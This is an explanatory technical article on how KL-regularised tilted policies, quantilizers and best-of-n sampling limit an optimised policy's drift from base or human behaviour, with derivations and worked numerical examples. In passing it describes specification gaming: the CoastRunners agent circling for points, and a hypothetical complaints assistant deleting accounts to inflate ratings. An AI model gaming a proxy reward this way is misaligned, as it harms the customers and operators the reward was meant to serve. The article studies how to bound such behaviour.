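# How far tilted and KL-regularised policies can drift from demonstrated human behaviour

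## The three distributions and the measures of distance between them

A machine-learning system can acquire a skill by imitation or by optimisation. An imitator learns to predict what people do in a given situation and acts on its predictions, so it ends up about as good as they are. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on a numerical measure of success, and it may settle on something no person would have done. Some methods combine the two by training a model on human demonstrations, then shifting its probabilities towards actions that score well while limiting how far the probabilities may move. For example, language-model developers often train a chatbot on example answers, then fine-tune it on a reward with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Designers hope the resulting system will do better than its demonstrators and still behave recognisably like them. How strongly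 the mathematics supports that hope depends on how one measures the drift and which distribution one measures it from.

### Human, base and optimised policies

A policy is a rule that gives every available action a probability in every situation. For an assistant that handles customer complaints, the situation is the complaint and the actions are the things the assistant could do about it. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is either the next token (a word or part of one) or the whole response as a single choice. This section compares three policies, whose probabilities for an action a in a fixed situation are written h(a), b(a) and π(a).

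The human distribution, h, consists of the true probabilities with which the demonstrators act. Designers can't observe h directly. They have only a finite record of what people did, perhaps a few thousand complaints, and an action that people take once in a million cases will almost certainly be missing from it. The base policy, b, is the distribution from which optimisation starts. Ideally b would be h itself, but in practice it is an imitator, a model trained to predict the demonstrators' actions. The optimised policy, π, results from reweighting or fine-tuning b towards higher reward. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms trusted, base and proposed policies, while researchers who fine-tune language models usually call b the reference policy.

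Every bound on drift compares two of these three distributions. Designers can compute π(a) and b(a) for any action a, because they run both models, so they limit π relative to b. Training the imitator brings b towards h. Safety, however, depends on whether the finished system does things that the demonstrators would not, which is a question about π and h. If b equals h, a bound on π relative to b is also a bound on π relative to h. If b is only a model of h, we have to combine the bound between π and b with one between b and h. Almost everyone uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which does not obey the triangle inequality, so small divergences between π and b and between b and h do not guarantee a small divergence between π and h.

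### Why closeness to people is worth having

Optimisation acts on a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designers want. For example, the average customer rating is a proxy for good service. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning system maximised its score by circling to hit one boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Human players mostly race. The case for staying near human behaviour generalises from this example by assuming that the harms a proxy reward misses are rare among human actions.

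Carey states the assumption precisely. True performance is U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward the designer wrote down and I is an implicit reward the designer left out, which is unknown and may be hugely negative for some actions. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" when the average of I(a) over human actions is at least −k. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar assumption, that an unknown, non-negative cost averages at most 1 under a reference distribution such as human choices. The assumption therefore limits frequency times severity, so an action with a cost of a million can exist as long as people take it no more than about once in a million times.

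*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post on the same framework, justifies this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to put some failures into the reward, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes that the teacher also makes often. Without some assumption of this kind, no strategy is safe, because any action the system takes could carry the hidden cost. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they be wise.

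Copying human behaviour can still fail, because the demonstrators may themselves exploit the measure of performance. The discussion beneath *When to use quantilization* gives the example of schoolteachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who might all teach to the test as hard as they can. A system that copies them would do the same. Human actions also have remote consequences, good and bad, that no demonstrator notices. For a fully general, autonomous task, the post treats the hidden part of the reward as unbounded in both directions, and then only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. Even for narrower tasks, it requires that the system not reduce the frequency of large benefits that people produce without anyone recording them. The mathematics of drift can show that π stays near h, but it assumes that h is safe and does not help if h is dangerous.

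### Where the idea came from

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers in a 2015 paper for the 2016 AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society. An agent that maximises expected utility might try to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. It reports that drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected cost of following the base distribution.

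The KL penalty comes from control theory, where Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik studied agents that maximise reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to models that generate sequences. Jaques and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next note in melodies and froze a copy of it. They then trained a second network with a reward based on rules of music theory and a penalty for KL divergence from the frozen copy. They also used the method to generate drug-like molecules. Their motive was similar to Taylor's, though with lower stakes: designers often cannot fully trust a hand-written reward. Earlier researchers had used the pre-trained network only as a starting point, so reward training overwrote what it had learned from data.

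The same penalty became common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers and train a language model to score well on it. Cohen and colleagues give ChatGPT as the most prominent case. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. The exact optimum of the penalised objective multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward and renormalises, hence the name "tilted" policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats this objective as standard, but notes that some recent methods with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, drop the penalty to allow larger shifts. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several 2025 papers that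 report better performance without it. The training objective of such systems does not limit drift, so a bound that relies on the penalty does not apply to them.

### Measuring the distance

Quantilizers limit the change in each action's probability, and KL penalties limit an average over actions. Both limits involve the density ratio π(a)/b(a), the factor by which optimisation has multiplied the probability of action a. Suppose the complaints assistant can either investigate a complaint or refund at once. The base policy b refunds at once in 10% of cases, and π, which has been optimised for customer ratings, does so in 50%. The density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the refund and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the investigation.

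| Measure | Definition | Value for the two-action example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between π(a) and b(a) | ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40 |
| KL(π‖b) | Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/b(a)] | 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.56 ≈ 0.51 nats |
| KL(b‖π) | Σ b(a) ln[b(a)/π(a)] | 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8 ≈ 0.37 nats |
| Chi-squared | Σ [π(a) − b(a)]²/b(a) | 0.16/0.1 + 0.16/0.9 ≈ 1.78 |
| Rényi, order 2 | ln Σ π(a)²/b(a) | ln 2.78 ≈ 1.02 nats |
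| Rényi, order ∞ | ln of the largest π(a)/b(a) | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. It does not account for how rare an action was originally. Raising an action's probability from 10% to 50% counts for 0.4, and so does raising it from zero to 40%, although only the second change introduces a new action. These values follow the convention in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which halves the sum of the absolute differences in probability. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) omits the factor of one half and would give 0.8 for each change.

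KL(π‖b) is the average, under π, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7. In the example, the refund contributes +0.80 and the investigation −0.29. Individual terms can be negative, but their sum is always at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as the expected amount of evidence for π that an observer would collect by watching π's actions without knowing whether π or b was producing them.

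The chi-squared divergence squares the changes before averaging, so large ratios weigh more heavily. It also equals the average density ratio under π, minus one. Rényi divergence turns that weighting into an adjustable setting, the order α:

D_α(π‖b) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ π(a)^α b(a)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, the formula tends to KL(π‖b). At α = 2 it gives ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, the action with the largest ratio dominates the sum, and the formula tends to the largest log density ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as α rises, so the values in the example rise from 0.51 through 1.02 to 1.61.

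A ratio cap, which requires π(a) to be at most b(a)/q for every action, is equivalent to a limit of ln(1/q) on the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Because of that ordering, the cap also limits KL(π‖b) to ln(1/q), but a policy can satisfy this KL limit and still violate the cap. The two divergences are equal when π is b restricted to an event of probability q, since van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence is then ln(1/q) at every order.

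### The direction of KL

The two KL figures in the table, 0.51 and 0.37, are close, but they differ sharply when an action is rare under the base policy. If the base policy refunds at once in one case in a thousand and π still does so in half, KL(π‖b) rises to 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the base probability falls towards zero. KL(b‖π) is 0.69 nats and cannot exceed ln 2, however rare the refund is under the base policy.

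The difference arises because each divergence averages over a different policy's actions. KL(π‖b) weights each action by how often π takes it, and the logarithm is large if b hardly ever takes that action, so new behaviour adds a lot to the divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL term as a penalty for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. If b gives an action probability zero, no policy with a finite KL(π‖b) can take it. Dropping an old behaviour can add little to KL(π‖b). If π differs from b only in never refunding at once, which b did in 10% of cases, KL(π‖b) is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while KL(b‖π) is infinite.

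An imitator's training loss is instead averaged over the actions people took, with each action a contributing −ln b(a). With enough data, this average equals the entropy of h, which training cannot change, plus KL(h‖b), so lowering the loss means lowering KL(h‖b). The loss is high when b gives very little probability to things people often do. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in its training data, so the model has to spread some probability over all of it. Giving a little probability to actions people never take raises the loss only slightly. If b matches h except that it gives 1% to such an action and scales everything else down to make room, KL(h‖b) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

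Machine-learning researchers call the divergence forward KL, or mode-covering, when it is weighted by the human or reference distribution, and reverse KL, or mode-seeking, when it is weighted by the optimised policy. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classes the two usual stages of language-model training, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning, as forward and reverse KL respectively. However, the penalty applied during reinforcement learning can use either direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both on a small language model learning mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than the task rewarded.

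In the usual pipeline, imitation makes KL(h‖b) small and optimisation keeps KL(π‖b) small. The base policy b is the second argument in both, and neither measures the divergence between π and h.

### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose the complaints assistant can also delete the customer's account, which the base policy does with probability one in a million. The proxy reward is the average rating from customers who remain, so deleting the account raises it by preventing a bad rating.

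Allowing the optimiser a factor of 100 could mean either of two limits. One is a ratio cap with q = 0.01, under which no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it was under b. The other is a KL budget of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, for the whole handling of the complaint. The two limits match for a policy that keeps only the best 1% of the base policy's behaviour, but the optimiser can use any policy its limit permits. How probable can it make the deletion under each limit? And does either limit still protect the customer if the one-in-a-million probability comes from a model of the staff, and the staff themselves would never delete an account?

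## Exponential tilting and the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, developers train a language model's policy to maximise expected reward minus β times KL(π‖b), where β is the extra expected reward needed to offset one nat of drift. The tilted policy is the exact optimum of this objective, and its formula shows how far each action's probability can move. Trained systems only approximate this formula, and for some popular methods its limits on drift do not hold at all.

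### Deriving the tilted policy

Take one situation, such as a single complaint, and write r(a) for the proxy reward of action a. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖b).

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(a) = b(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ b(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one, which requires Z to be finite. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the two policies:

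r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/b(a)] + β ln Z.

When we substitute this into J, the base probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β ln Z. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this identity for single responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories, so an "action" in the formula can also be an entire episode.

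The tilt multiplies the odds between two actions by exp(difference in reward/β). In the earlier example, optimisation raised immediate refunds from 10% to 50% of cases, which multiplied their odds by nine. A tilt does this if the reward for a refund is β ln 9, or about 2.2β, higher than the reward for an investigation. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward.

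Two actions with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under b. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) checked this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, using a small simulation with 100 actions in four blocks, two of which earned a reward. Reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty kept using both rewarded blocks. They also studied an alternative method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The optimum of this method tilts b by how much that answer raises each response's probability. In the simulation, the resulting policy collapsed onto whichever rewarded block b already favoured.

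### A penalty or a budget

Designers could instead set a KL budget Δ and maximise expected reward within it. The solution is again a tilted policy. Choose β so that KL(π*‖b) is exactly Δ, and let π be any other policy within the budget. Since π* maximises J,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖b) ≤ E_π*[r] − βΔ.

If a policy π has a KL divergence from the base policy b of at most Δ, its expected score E_π[r] cannot exceed that of the tilted policy π* whose divergence is Δ. As the penalty weight β falls, the tilted policy's divergence rises from zero towards ln(1/p), where p is the total base probability of the highest-scoring actions. Raising the budget Δ above ln(1/p) does not increase the expected score, because the policy already takes only those actions.

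Designers who use a penalty choose its weight and find out afterwards how far the policy drifted, while those who use a budget choose the amount of drift, which then determines the weight. Mroueh defines the budget as an average over prompts and applies a single β to all of them, so the policy can stay close to b on most prompts and move far from it on a few.

Developers can also enforce a budget by stopping training when the measured KL reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. However, the proof above covers only the best policy within the budget, and a run that stops at Δ nats may have reached a quite different policy.

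### The tilt as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds it inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the base policy's texts given that the reader finds them inoffensive. Z is the probability that the reader finds a random text from b inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent readers had both found the text inoffensive.

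Nobody can compute this posterior directly for a language model, so training searches for the nearest policy that the network can represent, a method statisticians call variational inference. Because J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), raising J brings π closer to the posterior, and J is a lower bound on ln Z when β is 1.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and the model loses the variety of its training data. The reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. Designers can also choose a target that isn't exponential. To rule out swearing, for example, they could discard every text that contains a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If a fraction p of the base policy's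 texts are clean, the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/p) nats from the base policy.

The Bayesian reading doesn't make drift any safer, because the evidence is still a proxy reward and the prior is still b. Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found. The distribution of the base policy's rewards explains this relationship.

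### How far a tilt can move the policy

Suppose all rewards lie in a range of width R. The largest value of exp(r/β) is then at most exp(R/β) times the smallest. Z is an average of these values, so it lies between them, and

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(a)/b(a) ≤ exp(R/β).

A tilted policy with a bounded reward therefore obeys a ratio cap with q = exp(−R/β), which limits KL(π*‖b) to R/β.

A second bound is tighter for gentle tilts. Write t for 1/β and define the log moment generating function of the reward under b,

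K(t) = ln Σ b(a) exp(t r(a)),

which is ln Z as a function of t. Its first derivative, K′(t), is the mean reward under the tilted policy, and its second, K″(t), is the variance of the reward under that policy. Putting the tilted policy into the definition of KL gives

KL(π*‖b) = t K′(t) − K(t).

The derivative of the right-hand side is t K″(t), so as the tilt increases, the divergence grows at a rate of t times the variance of the reward. A quantity confined to a range of width R has a variance of at most R²/4, which it reaches by spending half its time at each end. Integrating t R²/4 from 0 to 1/β gives

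KL(π*‖b) ≤ R²/(8β²).

This bound is the smaller of the two when R/β is below 8.

If the base policy succeeds at a task 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, tilting at β = 0.2 gives each success a weight of exp(5), about 148. Z is 0.99 + 0.01 × 148.4 ≈ 2.47, so the success rate rises to 1.484/2.47, or about 60%. The divergence is 5 × 0.60 − ln 2.47, or about 2.1 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

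| β | Success rate | KL(π*‖b), nats | Upper bound on KL | Density ratio for successes | Ratio cap, exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 60 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 10 | 99.6 | 22,026 |

Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Below β = 0.1, the bounds keep growing but the policy can change little further, since it cannot succeed more than 100% of the time or drift more than ln 100 nats. The bounds use only R and β, so they do not account for these limits.

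The drift also depends heavily on how often b succeeds. If b succeeded once in a million attempts, the same β of 0.2 would raise the success rate to only about 0.015%, with a KL of 0.0006 nats. This is reassuring about the assistant that can delete a customer's account. If deletion earns the top reward in the task with the 1% success rate, the tilt at β = 0.2 raises its probability 60-fold, but only from one in a million to 60 in a million. This limit follows from the exact form of the tilted policy, and other policies with a KL of 2.1 nats may exceed it.

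### How much reward a KL budget can buy

The same algebra limits how much reward any policy can gain from a given amount of drift. No policy's J exceeds β ln Z. Writing this with t = 1/β and subtracting the base policy's mean reward from both sides gives, for every π and every t > 0,

E_π[r] − E_b[r] ≤ [KL(π‖b) + ψ(t)] / t, where ψ(t) = K(t) − t E_b[r].

Mroueh applies this inequality, known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound, to rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the base policy. This means that ψ(t) is at most σ²t²/2 for some σ, or roughly that very high and very low rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The right-hand side is then at most KL/t + σ²t/2. It is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, which gives

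E_π[r] − E_b[r] ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖b)).

A reward confined to a range of width R is sub-Gaussian with σ² = R²/4, so its gain is at most R√(KL/2). This bound can be loose. In the example with β = 0.2, the bound is 1.02, while the actual gain is 0.59 and no policy could gain more than 0.99.

For a normally distributed reward, the limit is exact. If r has mean μ and variance σ² under b, tilting moves the mean to μ + σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain of σ²/β equals √(2σ² KL). The divergence therefore grows with the square of the gain: raising the average reward by one standard deviation requires half a nat, two require 2 nats and three require 4.5 nats.

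The inequality holds for every policy, however developers produce it, and depends only on the policy's KL divergence from b and the distribution of rewards under b. To reach a higher average reward, a policy has to shift probability towards actions that earn higher rewards, and the KL divergence this requires, in nats, is roughly the logarithm of how rare those actions were under b. If rewards are normally distributed, those x above the mean have a frequency of roughly exp(−x²/2σ²), so the required KL grows with x², and the gain in average reward grows with the square root of the KL. If the frequency falls only as exp(−x/c), the required KL grows in proportion to x. For rewards with such tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh's limit has an extra term, c·KL. A better training algorithm can bring a policy closer to the limit, but only a different base policy or a different reward can raise the limit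 at a given KL.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the inequality with an equation for the tilted policy. Its gain is exactly

β [KL(π*‖b) + KL(b‖π*)].

In the example, this is 0.2 × (2.09 + 0.86) = 0.59. They present the result as disproving the square-root law. That claim is too strong, because the two formulas agree exactly for normal rewards and approximately for any gentle tilt, where the gain is close to Var(r)/β and the divergence to Var(r)/(2β²). The new formula is more useful for large tilts of rewards that are far from normal. The gain also equals the covariance, under b, between r and exp(r/β)/Z, so developers can estimate it from base-policy samples before training.

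### Where trained policies depart from the formula

The bounds based on R assume that the reward has a known range, but Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a linear layer whose output is unbounded above and below. If rewards under b are normally distributed, KL(π*‖b) is finite, but the density ratio exp(r/β)/Z grows without limit as r rises. If the probability of high rewards falls more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite and no tilted policy exists. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so R is finite, but a single extremely high score is enough to make it very large. Clipping the reward restores a known range, and a program that marks answers right or wrong has R = 1.

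Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) rearranges the earlier identity to measure what is missing:

KL(π‖π*) = [J(π*) − J(π)] / β.

At β = 0.2, a policy π whose J is 0.02 below the maximum is 0.1 nats from the tilted policy π*. At that distance, an action with a probability of one in a million under π* can have a probability of about 1.2% under π. A policy with a nearly optimal J can therefore exceed the ratio cap.

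The gap can be large in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each level of KL for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering dangerous prompts safely. The models they trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well below this limit at every KL tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-n sampling, which approximates the tilt without training, came close to the limit. The trained policies had therefore drifted in ways that added little reward. Estimates of the limit are least certain at small β, where a few rare, high-scoring samples dominate the averages.

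Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider the penalised optimum a reasonable model of training even when developers omit the penalty, because training starts from b and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy typically stays near b. This tendency does not bound how far the policy can drift.

#### Estimating the divergence from samples

Developers cannot sum over every possible response, so they estimate KL(π‖b) from responses that the policy generates. They can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. If they add it to the loss, the training software differentiates it as though the sampled tokens were fixed, ignoring that changing π also changes which tokens are sampled. An estimate that is correct on average can then push the policy in the wrong direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares three common estimates, written here in terms of w = b(a)/π(a) for a sampled token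 a.

| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient when added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 = −ln w | KL(π‖b) | zero |
| K2 = ½ (ln w)² | generally differs from KL(π‖b) | gradient of KL(π‖b) |
| K3 = w − 1 − ln w | KL(π‖b) | gradient of KL(b‖π) |

GRPO usually adds K3 to the loss, so it penalises the opposite direction of KL from the one in the formula. For a single choice, the optimum under that penalty is π(a) = β b(a)/(λ − r(a)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with a 1% success rate and β = 0.2, success rises to 80% instead of 60%, and KL(π‖b) is 3.2 nats instead of 2.1. This exceeds the tilted policy's bound of 3.1 nats.

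Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the loss and the reward while training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Adding K1 to the loss either made training unstable or gave results similar to having no penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training collapse. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward produced better models. It is the only one of the four options with the correct gradient for whole responses. At β = 0.05, the smaller model scored on average 6% higher in relative terms with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss on mathematics, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training domain.

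Developers save time by training on responses from an earlier version of the policy, but this adds another error. Shah and colleagues find that none of the four options then has the correct gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a correction that multiplies K3 by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier one. According to the same report, a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

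Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, identify two ways to train on such old responses without changing the optimal policy. One is to reweight each whole response by its change in probability, but the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with length. The other relies on the KL penalty. At the tilted optimum, r − β ln(π*/b) equals β ln Z for every response, so if training subtracts that constant, the update is zero regardless of which policy produced the responses. Other choices may push the policy away from the optimum even after it gets there.

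#### Preference training without the policy's own outputs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the formula into its training loss. It expresses the reward as β ln(π/b) + β ln Z and fits π to a fixed set of human preferences between pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so ln Z cancels, and developers need neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from π. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that the often-claimed equivalence between DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty holds only if β ln(π/b) matches the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on every possible response, which finite data cannot ensure.

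The trouble comes from responses missing from the data. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and people prefer A. The loss depends on the ratio of π(A) to π(B), so training can shrink both probabilities by the same factor without changing the loss. The freed probability could go to a third response, C, that nobody has rated. If C had a base probability of one in a million and π now gives it 99%, KL(π‖b) is almost 14 nats. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that KL(π‖b) can be unbounded under DPO when the base policy covers the possible responses poorly.

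Any policy π with the same support as b is the tilted policy for the reward β ln(π/b), so the tilted form does not itself limit drift. The earlier bounds relied on a fixed reward with a known range. DPO has no such reward, because the reward implied by π changes throughout training.

Other analyses find further differences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, the policy DPO produces depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and can earn less average reward than the base policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines cases where the worse response is so much more likely under b that it remains more likely after tilting. In these cases RLHF still makes the trade-off its objective specifies, which developers can adjust through β, but it is no longer equivalent to DPO. *Correcting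 the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) concludes that DPO's form of KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the data cover the responses poorly.

One remedy is to measure drift on the current policy's own responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) supplements the fixed preference data with unlabelled responses from that policy, so that training can estimate and penalise KL(π‖b) directly.

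## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer samples only from the best fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, so however extreme the rewards are, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, has a similar cap of n and is simpler to run. A tilted policy has such a cap only if the reward has a known range and training reaches the exact optimum. A cap on this ratio also limits the expected amount of any hidden harm, including harms the designer has never thought of, to the same multiple of its level under the base policy. The limit is therefore less useful when the base policy already causes a lot of harm.

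### Defining a quantilizer

Rank the actions by proxy reward, r(a). Let M be the lowest score for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. Call this total B, and let T be the total base probability of the actions that score exactly M. A q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

- b(a)/q if r(a) > M
- [b(a)/q] × (q − B)/T if r(a) = M
- 0 if r(a) < M.

The middle line divides what remains of q among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, as in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Carey, following Taylor's original paper, lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily. Both versions satisfy the same cap.

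Suppose the complaints assistant's base policy offers a voucher in 2% of cases, refunds at once in 10% and investigates in 88%, and customers rate vouchers highest and investigations lowest. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 samples only from the highest-rated 5% of this distribution. Vouchers make up two of those five percentage points and refunds the other three, so the assistant now offers vouchers in 0.02/0.05 = 40% of cases, refunds at once in 60% and never investigates. At q = 1 a quantilizer is the same as the base policy, and as q approaches zero it takes only the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

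Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, ask why the system should choose at random instead of always taking, say, the action at the 95th percentile. If a policy always takes the same action, that action's density ratio is 1/b(a), which is enormous when the action is rare. If the action is harmful, the system does harm every time. Another commenter asks whether a clever system could fill the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. It could not, because a quantilizer weights actions by their base probability, and splitting an action into variants leaves their total probability unchanged.

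### The two theorems

Taylor's first result concerns costs. Let c(a) be any cost function that is never negative. Then

E_π[c] ≤ E_b[c]/q.

Every case of the definition gives π(a) ≤ b(a)/q, so multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions proves the bound. The designer does not need to know c, and the bound holds even if the proxy reward is badly wrong.

The converse also holds. If a policy satisfies the cost bound for every non-negative cost function, it satisfies the bound for the function that equals 1 for a particular action a and 0 for all others. The expected cost is then π(a) under the policy and b(a) under the base policy, so π(a) ≤ b(a)/q. Bounding every cost function is therefore equivalent to capping the density ratio, and a weaker constraint, such as a KL budget, cannot guarantee the bound for every cost function.

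The second result is that no policy obeying the cap has a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer. Let π be the quantilizer and ρ any other policy under the same cap, and consider the sum

Σ [π(a) − ρ(a)] [r(a) − M].

The quantilizer π assigns the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows before it assigns any to the others. For actions that score above M, π is therefore at the cap, so neither factor is negative. For actions that score below M, π is zero, so neither factor is positive. Actions at M contribute nothing, so the sum is at least zero. Since the probabilities of both policies add up to one, the terms in M cancel and leave E_π[r] ≥ E_ρ[r].

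A quantilizer is thus the best policy under a ratio cap, just as a tilted policy is the best under a KL budget. The Alignment Forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats both as policies that maximise expected reward minus a multiple of the Rényi divergence from b. Order 1 gives the exponential tilt and order infinity gives a quantilizer. At any finite order, the optimal policy may still raise some actions' probabilities by a very large factor.

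The cap also limits indirect routes to extreme behaviour. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough, so it might build a second system that maximises, since its results would be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely build one if the base policy rarely does.

### Best-of-n sampling

To run a quantilizer exactly, the designer needs to know the threshold M in each situation. Best-of-n sampling doesn't require the threshold. The system draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return action a only if at least one of the draws was a, which has probability at most n b(a). So best-of-n obeys the same ratio cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and the same bound on costs. This holds however the system chooses among the draws.

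The exact probabilities are also simple. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two actions share a score,

π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ,

where F(a) is the base probability of scoring at most r(a) and F⁻(a) is the base probability of scoring strictly less. For the winner to be a, all n draws must score at most r(a), and they must not all score less.

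To find the KL divergence, describe each action by u, the share of the base policy's behaviour that scores below it. If rewards are continuous and never tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. Under best-of-n its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below the winner. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

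KL(π‖b) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound when there are finitely many responses with distinct scores. Researchers had long treated it as exact for language models. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh extended the bound to infinite sets of responses and to rewards that can tie, and proved that the formula is exact for continuous rewards that give every response a different score.

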